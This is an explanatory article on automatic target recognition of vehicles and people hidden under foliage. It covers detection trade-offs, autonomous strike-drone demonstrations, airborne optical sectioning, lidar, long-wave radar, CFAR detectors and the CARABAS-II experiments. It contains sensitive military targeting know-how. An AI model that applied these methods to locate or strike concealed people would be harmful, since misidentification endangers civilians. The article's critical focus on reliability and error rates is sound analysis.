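# Automatic recognition of targets hidden under foliage, and how reliable it is

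## What automatic target recognition does and why foliage makes it hard

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns each one a type. The data can come from an ordinary camera, a heat-sensing camera, a radar or a laser scanner, and the objects are mostly vehicles, aircraft, ships and people. The idea is nearly as old as radar, whose early operators listened to the returned signal as sound and learned to tell what had reflected it.

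Armies want automatic target recognition because sensors now produce more imagery than people can look at. *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues, 2022) argues for automating the reading of radar images because the number of sensors is growing and there aren't enough trained analysts. Soldiers with small drones have the same problem on a smaller scale. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes US squads watching the video feed themselves, for long periods, over large areas of terrain.

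Some researchers use the term ATR only for the last step, classifying an object that has already been found. Masarik and colleagues use it for the whole process, from raw image to labelled object. The wider sense is more useful for forests, where finding the object is much of the difficulty.

A drone might search ten square kilometres of woodland where five military vehicles, a forestry machine and a family car stand under the trees, the owners of the last two having gone for a walk. Its sensor collects whatever light, heat or radar echoes get through the leaves. Detection software picks out places in the data where something seems to be present. Classification software then assigns each place a type, such as truck or tank, and a score for how well it fits. The system reports only the places whose scores pass a threshold. A soldier then judges the report, or other software acts on it. If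 the outcome is an attack, the weapon hits whatever is at the reported position.

Each stage works only with what the previous stage passed on. If the detector misses a vehicle, the classifier never processes it. If the classifier labels the forestry machine a tank, the soldier sees a box marked "tank" on the screen and starts judging the target from that label.

### Two errors and one threshold

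The system can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to report a real target, and a false alarm is a report of a target where there is none. Clutter, meaning trunks, rocks, fences and other non-targets that return a signal, can cause a false alarm. So can a confuser, which is an object that resembles a target, like the forestry machine.

These counts give three measures. The probability of detection is the number of targets reported divided by the number of targets present. The false alarm rate is the number of false reports per square kilometre searched. Precision is the number of correct reports divided by the total number of reports. It is the likelihood that an alarm is real, which is what a soldier would want to know.

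Changing the threshold changes all three. The counts below are invented for the example of five military vehicles in ten square kilometres.

| Threshold | Targets reported (of 5) | False reports | Probability of detection | False alarms per km² | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 60% | 0.4 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 80% | 1.2 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 45 | 100% | 4.5 | 10% |

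Suppose the single false report at a threshold of 0.9 is the forestry machine. It is big, metal and about the right shape, and it scored higher than three of the five real vehicles, so any threshold that removes it also removes those three. At 0.7 the list also includes the family car. By 0.3 the list is mostly rocks, log piles and clumps of trunks, and finding the fifth vehicle adds 33 false reports.

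The best row depends on how the reports will be used. A patrol looking for places to check might accept the bottom row, if someone has time to look at fifty images. If a weapon attacks everything the software reports, even the top row means that one strike in three hits the wrong object. Precision also depends on how many targets are in the wood. If the five vehicles left, every remaining report would be false. A low false alarm rate is therefore not enough, on its own, to judge how far to trust an alarm.

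Designers often choose an acceptable false alarm probability, model the statistics of the background, and calculate the detection threshold that should produce that probability. Masarik and colleagues do this for the first stage of their radar detector. The method is sound as long as the real background matches the model, but a forest can differ from it in many ways.

Testers usually show the whole trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They sweep the threshold from high to low and plot a point for each setting, with the probability of detection on the vertical axis and false alarms on the horizontal axis. The textbook version measures false alarms as the share of non-targets that the system wrongly reports. This works for a fixed set of test images but works badly for a search over open ground, because nobody can say how many non-targets a forest contains. People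 who test search systems therefore tend to plot false alarms per square kilometre instead. The four rows of the table are four points on such a curve.

A good system has a curve that climbs steeply near the left edge, which means it finds most targets with few false alarms. In the textbook version, random guessing produces a straight diagonal. Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the curve. Getting a better curve requires a better sensor, better software or an easier scene. A claim such as "90% detection" is meaningless without the false alarm rate, because any system with a movable threshold can reach 90% if its owner accepts enough false alarms.

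### Why concealment hurts twice

Leaves, branches and nets absorb and scatter part of the signal. Radar and laser pulses pass through them twice, on the way down and on the way back. This weakens the target's return and lowers its score. If the weaker return were the only problem, an operator could handle it by lowering the threshold.

The canopy also breaks up the signal that gets through. A sensor can show the outline, turret, gun and shadow of a tank in a field, but the same tank under spruce may appear as a few scattered bright or warm patches, and a forest is full of similar patches. So the details that would distinguish the tank from a boulder are lost just when the operator needs to accept weaker evidence.

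A simplified calculation illustrates how badly the two effects combine. Suppose the software scores every patch of ground. In open country, the scores of empty patches follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of patches with a vehicle have the same spread but a mean of 4. A threshold of 3.09 then catches 82% of vehicles and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 empty patches.

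When the vehicles are under trees, their scores centre on 2 instead of 4, and the scores of empty patches spread 1.5 times as widely because forest clutter is more varied than grass. With the same threshold, the software catches only 14% of the vehicles and raises more false alarms, about 20 per 1,000 empty patches. To catch 82% again, the operator has to lower the threshold to 1.09, which raises false alarms to about 230 per 1,000. The weaker signal alone would have raised that figure to 138, and the more varied clutter accounts for the rest.

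Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so nobody should use these figures to predict performance in the field. But the reasoning holds for any detector of this kind. Foliage lowers the whole ROC curve, and a threshold tuned on open ground is a poor guide to how the same system will perform in a wood.

Trees can cause false detections even when no targets are hidden under them. Masarik and colleagues run their detector on an airborne radar image of an open field with four target vehicles and a small group of trees at one side. The first stage flags all four vehicles and five places in the trees, a precision of 44%. A neural network trained to separate targets from clutter then rejects all five false detections and keeps all four vehicles.

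This is only one image, though, and the vehicles in it are in the open. The network is designed to discard returns from trees, so it might also discard a vehicle parked inside that clump. The image doesn't show how often that would happen.

### Who acts on the report

The consequences of a false alarm depend on who or what acts on it. Current systems have three levels of autonomy. Some software alerts a person to possible targets, some stays locked on a target that a person has chosen, and some selects and strikes targets by itself.

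The US military usually uses "aided target recognition", or AiTR, to mean cueing. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics* describes the algorithms' role as "rapid search and cueing". In the exercise Lafontaine reports, the drone launched, flew to the area, searched it and passed back detections with no further human action. Soldiers still chose the targets, and a squad leader who tried the system liked being able to decide which detection to nominate and call for engagement. As of August 2025, the Army had not yet fielded the system.

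In 2026 the Army's C5ISR Center, its research centre for sensors and communications, tested the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' feedback to adapt it to drone missions, according to ExecutiveGov. A live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona was to follow. The centre trains its models on images from a range of environments and aims to have them spot hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions. ExecutiveGov's report gives no probability of detection or false alarm rate for foliage or any other setting.

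In a second Army assessment that year, at Fort Benning in July, soldiers tried a small interceptor drone, the Bumblebee V2, with recognition software meant to hunt enemy drones automatically. Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley* reports that the task force's senior enlisted adviser thought the technology was trending in the right direction but still needed work. A drone against the sky is much easier to recognize than a truck in a wood, so his assessment is a reason for caution about claims that recognition under foliage is nearly solved.

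Software that only cues an operator can still be closely tied to firing a weapon. Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026) describes a Pentagon request for AiTR on the remotely operated gun turrets of military vehicles. The stated aim is to speed up engagements, mainly against small drones and secondarily against vehicles and people. The request requires a human in the loop and disqualifies any bidder who breaks the department's ethical principles for AI, but these conditions don't settle how many errors that person can catch when the system is meant to save time.

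Lock-on goes a step further by having the software follow a chosen target and steer the drone to it. The best-known users are Ukrainian crews with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera. Jamming or terrain often cuts the video link just before impact, so the pilot picks the target while the picture is still good and the software flies the final run. Turing Post's *Topic 39* describes one such kit, the ZIR module, which can lock onto vehicles from up to a kilometre away and follow them at 64 km/h, with operators approving the targets.

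The same article reports that AI raised the hit probability in trials from 10–20% to 70–80%. Even if that is right, the figure measures guidance, or how often the drone reaches the object the pilot chose. If the pilot chose the forestry machine by mistake, the software would make the drone more likely to hit it. Foliage adds another problem, since branches that pass between the camera and the vehicle can break the lock or shift it to something nearby.

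Some software selects and strikes a target without anyone approving that particular target. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* points out that Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, already finds and attacks radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. A transmitter can be found by its signal, but a parked vehicle has to be recognised by its appearance. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems and the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors demonstrated this kind of recognition in January 2026.

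The drone was a low-cost loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it finds something to attack. It flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320. All the processing ran on board. People set the mission and its limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but never had to step in.

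The flight showed that the full chain, from sensor to strike, can run on a small aircraft without a person choosing the target. One successful flight is little evidence of how often the chain would pick the wrong object, because a system that was right only one time in five would still produce a flight like this one time in five. Neither TechRadar nor Tom's Hardware mentions a civilian vehicle on the range, or a military one under trees. The drone didn't need its data link, but TechRadar reports that it kept the link throughout, so nobody saw what it would do after losing it. BAE's own release about the event doesn't mention the strike, and no procurement order has followed.

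Scaleout has published no error rates. Its product page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, claims that the model distinguishes several target types during the search, without further detail. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) is a longer engineering account of a strike demonstration at Karlskoga, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. It reports a temperature of −18 °C, a processing time of about 30 milliseconds per frame, and target positions accurate to within one or two metres. It omits the share of targets found and the number of false reports, both of which are needed to place the system on an ROC curve. It does acknowledge that heavy fog challenged the detection models.

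In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a test in California in which drones from the start-up Scout AI located and destroyed an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports this kind of work but says it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city, which is one reason for that difficulty. His company therefore sells a way to retrain models during an operation. A model that has worked well on snow may likewise work poorly when used to search a summer forest.

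## What sensors can receive through leaves

A leaf lets a little light through but scatters it too much to form an image. A camera above a forest therefore records the ground only through gaps in the canopy. Thermal cameras and laser scanners also depend on these gaps. Radar can work through leaves if its waves are long enough, but long waves give a much coarser image.

### Light and the gaps in the canopy

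A standard formula from forestry estimates how much of the ground is visible through a canopy:

P = exp(−G × LAI / cos θ)

P is the chance that a straight line from the camera reaches the ground without touching a leaf. LAI is the leaf area index, the number of square metres of leaf (counting one side) above each square metre of ground. G is the average shadow that one square metre of leaf casts along the line of sight, and it equals 0.5 when the leaves point in all directions at random. θ is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical. Dividing by cos θ accounts for the longer path of a slanting line through the leaves. The formula is an exponential because each thin layer of leaves blocks the same share of what the layers above let through.

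In a wood with a leaf area index of 4 and G = 0.5, the exponent is −2 for a sensor looking straight down. P is then 0.135, so about 14% of the ground is visible. At 60 degrees off vertical, cos θ is 0.5, so the exponent doubles to −4 and only about 2% is visible. A truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers 17.5 square metres. A camera directly overhead would record about 2.4 square metres of it, in scattered spots.

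When the leaves fall, the view from above improves from 14% to 61% if the bare branches have an area index of 1. Mapmakers schedule their flights for when the trees are bare, but an army searching in July can't. *Self-Supervised Tree-level Biomass Estimation in Urban Environments* (2026), for example, uses aerial photographs that the Canadian province of Ontario takes in early spring, after the snow has gone and before the leaves are out.

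The formula also assumes that leaves are scattered evenly. Real leaves cluster on twigs and in crowns, so a forest usually has more open space than the formula predicts, but much of it lies between the trees. The forest average can therefore overstate the open space above a vehicle directly under a crown.

### Why many views help, and where the help stops

A drone that moves a few metres sideways views the ground through different gaps in the leaves. If each view had an independent 13.5% chance of showing a given point on the ground, at least one of ten views would show it about 77% of the time (1 − 0.865¹⁰).

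Real views aren't independent, because the same leaves hang in front of the camera each time. *A Statistical View on Synthetic Aperture Imaging for Occlusion Removal* (Kurmi, Schedl and Bimber, 2019) points out that the pattern of obstructions stays mostly the same from one image to the next and only shifts against the ground. If a leaf shifts by less than its own width, it still covers part of what it covered before. A thick bough needs a larger shift, so the drone has to fly further, but its line of sight then becomes more oblique and passes through more leaves. If ten overlapping views are equivalent to only three independent ones, the 77% falls to 35%.

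Kurmi and colleagues at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, used this reasoning to calculate how far apart the views should be. The best spacing shifts an obstruction by exactly its own width in the image, and wider spacing adds nothing. They checked this against a laser scan of a forest patch and found that, for a camera at 50 metres, a spacing of 3.5 metres was enough for 98% of the obstructions. An earlier drone survey of a ruined 19th-century fortification under dense trees had used 504 images from an area 50 metres across. They found that 25 images from an area 14 metres across gave a picture with no significant loss.

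More images also stop helping after a while. The group merges its images by averaging them, so a point that shows in one view out of ten is still nine parts leaf in the merged picture. Kurmi and colleagues express this with a visibility score:

V = 1 − D² − D(1 − D) / N

D is the share of the ground that leaves block in a single view, and N is the number of properly spaced views. In the wood with a leaf area index of 4, D is 86.5%, and the score is 14% for one view and never exceeds 25%, however many views the drone collects. When D is 50%, the score can rise from 50% to 75%, the largest gain the formula allows, so merging views helps most in a forest of medium density. The formula predicts that 50 views achieve 98% of the possible gain, but in the laser-scanned forest they achieved 82.4%, because real trees are less uniform than the model assumes.

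Even a score of 25% can be useful because averaging turns the leaves into a fairly uniform haze, and software can remove much of it by stretching the contrast.

### Thermal cameras and airborne optical sectioning

Leaves also block the heat radiation that a thermal camera records, so the gap formula applies to thermal cameras unchanged. Their advantage is better contrast. A few visible spots of a person's warm back stand out against cold soil, while a few spots of a brown jacket wouldn't in an ordinary image. But branches in direct sun can look as warm as a body, so software can't detect people by warmth alone.

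The Linz group's method, airborne optical sectioning, combines thermal images with the many-views idea. A drone takes pictures from a series of known positions. The computer projects each picture onto a model of the ground and averages all the pixels that land on the same ground point. Objects on the ground line up from picture to picture, while leaves above it land somewhere different each time. A leaf at height o smears over a width b:

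b = o × a / (h − o)

When a drone flying at 35 metres combines photographs taken from across an area 30 metres wide, a leaf 15 metres above the ground smears across 22.5 metres. The effect is like that of a camera lens 30 metres wide, focused on the forest floor.

In *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020) tested the technique on volunteers lying in woods near Linz. The drone typically took about 360 thermal images over a 30-by-30-metre square in about ten minutes, and a neural network looked for people in the merged picture. It found 53 of 57 and made two false detections, some branches and a dog. Some test scenes repeat the same spot on the same day, so these weren't 57 independent trials.

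The merged images reached an average precision of 92.2%, against 24.8% for single images. This score averages precision as lowering the detection threshold lets the system find more of the targets. Merging reduced false alarms most in one empty conifer wood, where single images produced an average of 18 false detections each and the merged image produced none.

The result depended on image processing as well as the number of views. In two mixed-forest scenes, the network found nine of twelve people after software evened out the contrast, compared with one without that step.

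The gap between 92.2% and 24.8% also overstates the benefit of merging, because the 2020 network had learned what people look like from volunteers in an open meadow. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2021), in *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests*, trained a network on partly hidden people instead. Single images then scored 62%, and merging about 30 of them along a straight line raised that to 93%. At the threshold they used, single images gave 145 correct detections and 144 false ones, a precision of 50%. With the longest lines the counts were 173 and 37, a precision of 82%. (The same person can count more than once here, since the pictures overlap.)

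Capturing 30 images along a straight line takes about a tenth of the time needed to scan a full square, and the drone could process them in flight. On eight flights along fixed routes, the drone found 30 of 34 hidden people and raised one false alarm. Compass errors, which misalign the images, helped limit the average precision to 86%. Correcting the compass by hand afterwards raised it to 92%.

The flights covered only about 6 hectares, so one false alarm is equivalent to about 17 per square kilometre. The true rate could be much lower or several times higher, because a single event is far too little to estimate it from.

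The drone did better when it could check its own detections. In nine further flights, it flew a second line, at right angles to the first, over any spot where it had made a detection with at least 5% confidence. It found all eight people and raised no false alarms. With the usual threshold of 10% and no second pass, it would have missed two people and reported two who weren't there. Another check is to compare the results from several overlapping merged images. *Combined person classification with airborne optical sectioning* (Kurmi, Schedl and Bimber, 2022) found that this significantly reduces false detections. The paper's method also works at ground speeds of up to 10 metres per second.

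Schedl and colleagues flew only between October and April, so that bodies would be measurably warmer than their surroundings. They argue that the method will work in warm weather whenever the camera can still resolve a temperature difference, and that rescue is most urgent in the cold anyway. That is reasonable for lost hikers, but for a military search the tests leave out the hardest season, when the ground is warm and broadleaf trees are in full leaf. The flights over purely broadleaf forest in which the drone took a second look were in December, when those trees would normally have been bare.

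A truck that has just stopped has a hot engine, but after a night under the trees it may be close to the temperature of its surroundings. The human body keeps producing heat, so detection rates for people in cold woods are a poor guide to how often parked vehicles would be detected.

### Targets that move

Merging images taken one after another requires the target to stay in place. Taking one image per metre along a 30-metre line takes 30 seconds at one metre per second. Someone walking at 3 km/h covers 25 metres in that time and blurs into the background much as a leaf does. In the 2020 tests, the volunteers lay still or at most waved their hands.

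Several drones taking pictures at the same moment avoid much of this problem. In a simulation in *Drone swarm strategy for the detection and tracking of occluded targets* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Kurmi and Bimber, 2023), a swarm adjusted its formation to the gaps it found and made up to 72% of the target visible within 14 seconds. A fixed search pattern flown in sequence reached 51% after 75 seconds, and fixed sampling in parallel reached 19% in 3 seconds.

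The group built such a swarm with the German Aerospace Center. *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Strand and colleagues, 2025) reports field tests in which six drones achieved an average precision of 93.2% and an average recall, or probability of detection, of 95.9%. In dense forest, the swarm followed two people walking side by side and located them to within about half a metre. It lost them in 4 of 56 rounds of images and found them again in the next round each time. The percentages for tracking come from repeated looks at the same target, so they don't measure how often a swarm would find a new one.

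The swarm's software marks pixels that are unusually warm or unusually coloured for their surroundings, merges the marks from all six drones, and follows the most abnormal cluster. *Evaluation of Color Anomaly Detection in Multispectral Images For Synthetic Aperture Sensing* (2022) had earlier tested several such methods on merged images of open and forested land. These methods need no training examples, which is useful when every view through the leaves is different. But they only detect that something is unusual and don't recognise people, and in the 2025 tests large hot patches of ground sometimes counted as more unusual than the people.

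The swarm also looks for one target at a time. It accepts a cluster only if it is at least twice as abnormal as the next most abnormal one, and Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues acknowledge that the search fails when two clusters score about the same. If two similar trucks were parked in the same patch of forest, the swarm could therefore miss both.

In the same tests, the swarm tracked a car moving at up to 5 km/h through meadow and sparse forest without losing it. An off-the-shelf classifier applied to the best single picture identified the car with an average confidence of only 0.4, and as little as 0.02 when branches covered part of it. To get adequate labels, the experimenters had to accept any confidence above 0.01 and limit the labels to vehicle or person. A classifier trained on aerial pictures would probably do better, but Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues doubt that even a specially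 trained one could cope with dense forest.

*Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) uses optical sectioning and also fuses colour and thermal pictures. The thermal pictures make people and animals stand out, while the colour pictures preserve outlines and surroundings. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests* (2026) uses neural networks to rebuild the ground in three dimensions from colour images alone. Both still depend on light or heat coming through gaps in the leaves.

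### Laser ranging

A laser scanner, or lidar, sends out short pulses and times their echoes. Each echo becomes a point with a position and a height. A pulse spreads out on the way down, so part of it can bounce off a leaf while the rest continues through a gap and returns slightly later from something lower. Together the points form a cloud, with the canopy at the top, the ground at the bottom, and possibly the roof of a truck 3 metres above the ground.

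If the scanner sends ten pulses per square metre, about 175 are aimed at the truck. In the wood with a leaf area index of 4, about 24 of these reach it from directly above. That is probably enough to show a flat surface at the height of a truck, but it is too few to show the outline of a gun. At 60 degrees off vertical, only about three pulses reach the truck.

Lidar works at night and doesn't need the target to differ from the ground in temperature or colour. Fog, heavy rain and a thick summer canopy weaken it. Shrub leaves return points at the same height as a vehicle's roof, and ordinary mapping software may discard both because it is designed to find the ground and the treetops. *Self-Supervised Tree-level Biomass Estimation in Urban Environments*, for example, subtracts the height of the ground from that of the top surface to get tree height. Software that looks for vehicles has to keep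 the points between those two surfaces.

Kurmi and colleagues write that merged camera images are cheaper and more detailed than lidar, and also show the colour of the surface. But lidar measures height directly, so a patch of warm soil is much less likely to be mistaken for a truck.

### Radar and the price of long waves

An object scatters radio waves strongly when it is about as large as the wavelength or larger. At 10 gigahertz, a common frequency for detailed radar images, the waves are 3 centimetres long, about the size of leaves and twigs. At 55 megahertz they are 5.5 metres long, and a leaf barely disturbs them. Once the wavelength is much larger than the object, doubling the wavelength cuts the scattered power by a factor of 16. Trunks are big enough to still return a signal, so a long-wave radar image of a forest still has plenty of clutter.

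Leaves also absorb radio waves, mainly because they contain water. In *An empirical model for the vegetation screening effect* (2017), Krapivin, Varotsos and Marechek measured in the laboratory how signal loss depends on water content and frequency, from 0.8 to 10 gigahertz. They treated branches and trunks separately, for both deciduous and coniferous forest. In a real forest the loss also depends on tree species, depth of foliage and the angle at which the wave enters, according to *Signal Attenuation through Foliage Estimator (SAFE)* (2024), which describes software for predicting the loss.

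In SAFE's model, the signal fades quickly over the first few metres of foliage and more slowly after that. The fading slows because the direct wave has mostly died out and what remains has scattered among the leaves. A radio receiver may still be able to use that scattered energy, but an imaging radar needs echoes that travelled straight to the target and back, because it works out the target's position from their timing.

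The wavelength a radar needs depends on how much foliage it must penetrate. *A C-Band Fully Polarimetric Automotive Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2021) demonstrates a car radar that penetrates foliage at a wavelength of roughly 5 centimetres, compared with 4 millimetres for ordinary car radar. A wave that gets past roadside foliage won't necessarily get through 20 metres of forest, so radars built for searching under trees use much longer wavelengths. Sweden's CARABAS, which has detected vehicles hidden in forest, uses 20 to 90 megahertz, or wavelengths of about 3 to 15 metres.

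Radar waves cross the canopy twice, so if a tenth of the power gets through each way, only a hundredth remains after both crossings. *UWB Radar for through Foliage Imaging using Cyclic Prefix-based OFDM* (2021) models this as two multiplications, one for each direction. In its model, the foliage also shifts the wave's phase (the position of its peaks and troughs) by an amount that depends on frequency, viewing angle and where the radar is along its flight path. Synthetic aperture radar builds its image by lining up the phases of many echoes, so these shifts can blur the target as well as dim it.

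Long waves also limit how much detail the radar can record. The smallest difference in distance that a radar can resolve is

range resolution = c / 2B

where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the width of the band of frequencies that the radar transmits. The 2 is there because the signal travels out and back. With 70 megahertz of bandwidth the resolution is 2.1 metres. A radar at 10 gigahertz can easily spread its signal over 600 megahertz, which is only 6% of its frequency, and resolve 25 centimetres. A radar centred on 55 megahertz can't do that, because a 70-megahertz band already stretches from 20 to 90 and there is little room left below it.

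The table shows the effect for the truck. The bandwidths are plausible round figures, and the last column is calculated for a radar with the same resolution in both directions.

| Centre frequency | Wavelength | Bandwidth | Range resolution | Image cells covering a 7 × 2.5 m truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 MHz | 5.5 m | 70 MHz | 2.1 m | about 4 |
| 400 MHz | 75 cm | 200 MHz | 75 cm | about 31 |
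| 10 GHz | 3 cm | 600 MHz | 25 cm | 280 |

Equal resolution in both directions is hard to achieve with long waves. Resolution along the flight path is roughly λ / (4 sin(φ/2)), where λ is the wavelength and φ is the angle through which the radar views the target as it flies past. To resolve 2 metres at 55 megahertz, the radar has to view the truck through about 86 degrees, so the aircraft must fly nearly 19 kilometres if the truck is 10 kilometres away. At 10 gigahertz, 600 metres of flight is enough to resolve 25 centimetres. The foliage is also more likely to change the echoes between one end of a long flight and the other.

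The radar that best detects objects under trees is also the least able to identify them. A truck that covers only four cells appears as a bright blob, which may be very clear because a large metal object returns a strong echo at these wavelengths and the leaves hardly weaken it. But a tank or a forestry machine can produce a blob of about the same size.

An operator could use long-wave radar to find the blobs and then send a drone to look at each one. In the ten-square-kilometre wood with five military vehicles and a forestry machine, the drone would then have only a short list of places to search. At each place, though, it would still have to look through gaps in the leaves. In summer, about 14% of the object would be visible from above, and an engine that had been off all night might give off no heat.

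## How a detector picks candidates out of forest clutter

In a long-wave radar image of a forest, a detector has to pick out the few bright blobs worth examining from the many that come from trunks, boulders, fences and power lines. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues, 2018) describes detection as a fast filter that scans the whole image and passes small regions to slower software, which rejects more of the clutter and then classifies what is left.

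### A threshold that follows the clutter

A constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector sets a separate brightness threshold for every pixel, because a value that stands out in a bog may be ordinary among old pines. It places a square frame around the pixel, averages the brightness of the N pixels in the frame, and multiplies that average by a constant, α. If the central pixel is brighter than the result, the detector reports it.

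The detector ignores the pixels between the frame and the centre because a truck covers several pixels, and its own brightness would otherwise raise the threshold it has to exceed. El-Darymli and colleagues recommend making this gap about as wide as the largest object sought, and making the frame big enough to give an accurate estimate of the local clutter.

The probability that an empty pixel exceeds its threshold is

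Pfa = (1 + α/N)^(−N)

The formula holds if the clutter's power follows an exponential distribution, in which weak returns are common and returns become rarer by the same factor with each equal step up in power. The chance that an empty pixel exceeds a threshold t is then exp(−t/μ), where μ is the average clutter power. The threshold is α/N times the sum of the frame's pixels, so each of those pixels multiplies that chance by a factor that averages 1/(1 + α/N). Multiplying the N factors gives the formula. The average power μ cancels out, so the detector has the same false alarm rate in the bog and among the pines, and nobody has to measure the clutter in either place beforehand.

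Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, also gives the probability of detecting a target whose strength fluctuates and averages S times the clutter:

Pd = (1 + α/(N(1 + S)))^(−N)

The table applies both formulas to a frame of 32 pixels, with each pixel covering one square metre.

| False alarm probability per pixel | α | False alarms per km² | Detection, S = 10 | Detection, S = 100 |
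|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.7 | 100 | 38% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13.9 | 10 | 29% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 17.3 | 1 | 22% | 84% |

At a false alarm probability of one in 10,000, an image of 6 square kilometres with 6 million one-square-metre pixels produces 600 false alarms. At one in a million, there are still six, or one per square kilometre. The stricter setting only slightly reduces the chance of detecting a very bright target, but for a target only ten times as strong as the clutter, the chance falls from 38% to 22%.

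### Where the constant rate stops being constant

The formula also requires the pixels to be independent and to have the same average clutter, including the one under test. At the edge of a wood, the average differs between pixels. Suppose the forest returns ten times as much power as the meadow beside it, and the pixel under test is just inside the trees, with half of its frame in the meadow. The meadow lowers the average, and with the settings in the table's top row, an empty pixel there exceeds its threshold 59 times as often as intended. Weinberg's simulations show the same kind of jump when stronger clutter reaches the pixel under test.

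A second vehicle inside the frame has the opposite effect, because it raises the average. For a target with S = 100, one neighbouring pixel as bright as the target cuts detection in the top row from 90% to 68%. Trucks parked close together can therefore hide one another. Weinberg shows that a strong neighbour reduces detection less when the detector uses one of the higher values in the frame instead of the average.

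The exponential distribution itself is doubtful for long-wave images of forests. *2-D Rayleigh Autoregressive Moving Average Model for SAR Image Modeling* (Palm, Bayer and Cintra, 2022) gives the usual argument for it, that many small reflectors add up at random in each image cell. But in a long-wave image, a cell is likely to contain only one reflector that matters, such as a trunk. The model may still fit ordinary pixels well, but false alarms come from the rare, very bright ones, where a small error in the model can change the false-alarm rate many times over.

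### Subtracting an earlier image

Change detection compares a new image with an earlier one of the same place. A fence can be as bright as a truck, but it probably appears in both images, so the detector can discount it.

In the simplest version, the computer aligns the two images and subtracts the old one from the new one. A tree trunk with a brightness of 0.8 in both images gives a difference of 0. A truck with a brightness of 0.8, parked where the earlier image had 0.1, gives 0.7. A vehicle that has driven away gives a negative value.

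This works unusually well with long waves because the image mainly shows objects that stay in place, such as trunks and power lines, and barely shows the leaves and twigs that move and grow. Long-wave images also have almost no speckle, the grainy pattern that forms at shorter wavelengths when the echoes of many small reflectors in one cell interfere.

Plain subtraction assumes that the two images match apart from the changes, but noise, radio interference and small differences in the flight path also make them differ. A likelihood ratio test accounts for these differences. For each pair of pixel values, it divides the probability of observing them if a target has appeared by the probability if nothing has changed, and reports a change when the ratio is high enough. If both probabilities are right, no other test detects more targets at the same false alarm rate.

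Lundberg, Ulander and colleagues, in *A challenge problem for detection of targets in foliage*, use a version in which the clutter follows a normal distribution. For a target that is in the new image and not in the old one, their test simplifies to

T = z₁ − ρ (σ₁/σ₂) z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the new and old pixel values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the clutter in the two images, and ρ is the correlation between them. The formula reduces to subtraction when the spreads are equal and the correlation is 1. If the correlation is 0, the old image contains no useful information and its term drops out.

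The spread of the remaining clutter is √(1 − ρ²) times the original, where ρ is the correlation between the clutter in the two images. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 44% of the spread, while a correlation of 0.5 leaves 87%, which is hardly enough of a reduction to justify a second flight. The truck's signal loses almost nothing in either case because the truck wasn't in the old image. Change detection therefore depends on repeating the earlier flight closely, so that each trunk gives the same echo both times.

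### The CARABAS-II experiments

The best public evidence on detecting vehicles under trees comes from CARABAS-II, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's airborne long-wave radar. In early summer 2002 the agency flew it 150 times over a military test range at Vidsel, in northern Sweden. In 2006 Lundberg and colleagues released 24 of the resulting images as a challenge for other researchers, with their own detector as the baseline.

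Each image covers the same area of 2 by 3 kilometres and contains 25 military terrain vehicles under Scots pine. Ten are 4.4 metres long, and the other fifteen are truck-sized, at 6.8 or 7.8 metres. The experimenters arranged them in four layouts at two forest sites and took six images of each layout. The images have a resolution of about 2.5 metres.

The baseline detector pairs each image with one from another layout, taken on the same flight heading. It smooths both images, applies the likelihood ratio test, and runs a CFAR filter over the result. This filter subtracts the average of the surrounding frame and divides by the frame's standard deviation. The detector keeps values above 6, deletes specks too small to be vehicles, and then merges fragments that lie close together. A report within 10 metres of a vehicle's true position counts as a detection.

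Over all 24 pairs, the detector found 579 of 600 vehicles, or 97%, and raised 96 false alarms, or 0.67 per square kilometre.

The number of false alarms shows the risk of setting a threshold from theory alone. In a normal distribution, about one value in a billion lies more than six standard deviations above the average. For 24 images of 6 million pixels each, that predicts less than one false alarm in total, even before the detector deletes the specks. But the filter estimates the average and the spread from a small frame of pixels that partly repeat one another, and real clutter can contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

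The results also varied a lot between pairs of images. In one pair, the detector found only 17 of the 25 vehicles and raised 10 false alarms. When the same two images swapped roles, it raised 29 false alarms. Together, these two pairs account for 41% of all the false alarms. On the next flight over the same vehicles, on the same heading, the detector found all 25. The published list of operating conditions shows no difference between the two flights, so nobody could have used it to predict which image would fail.

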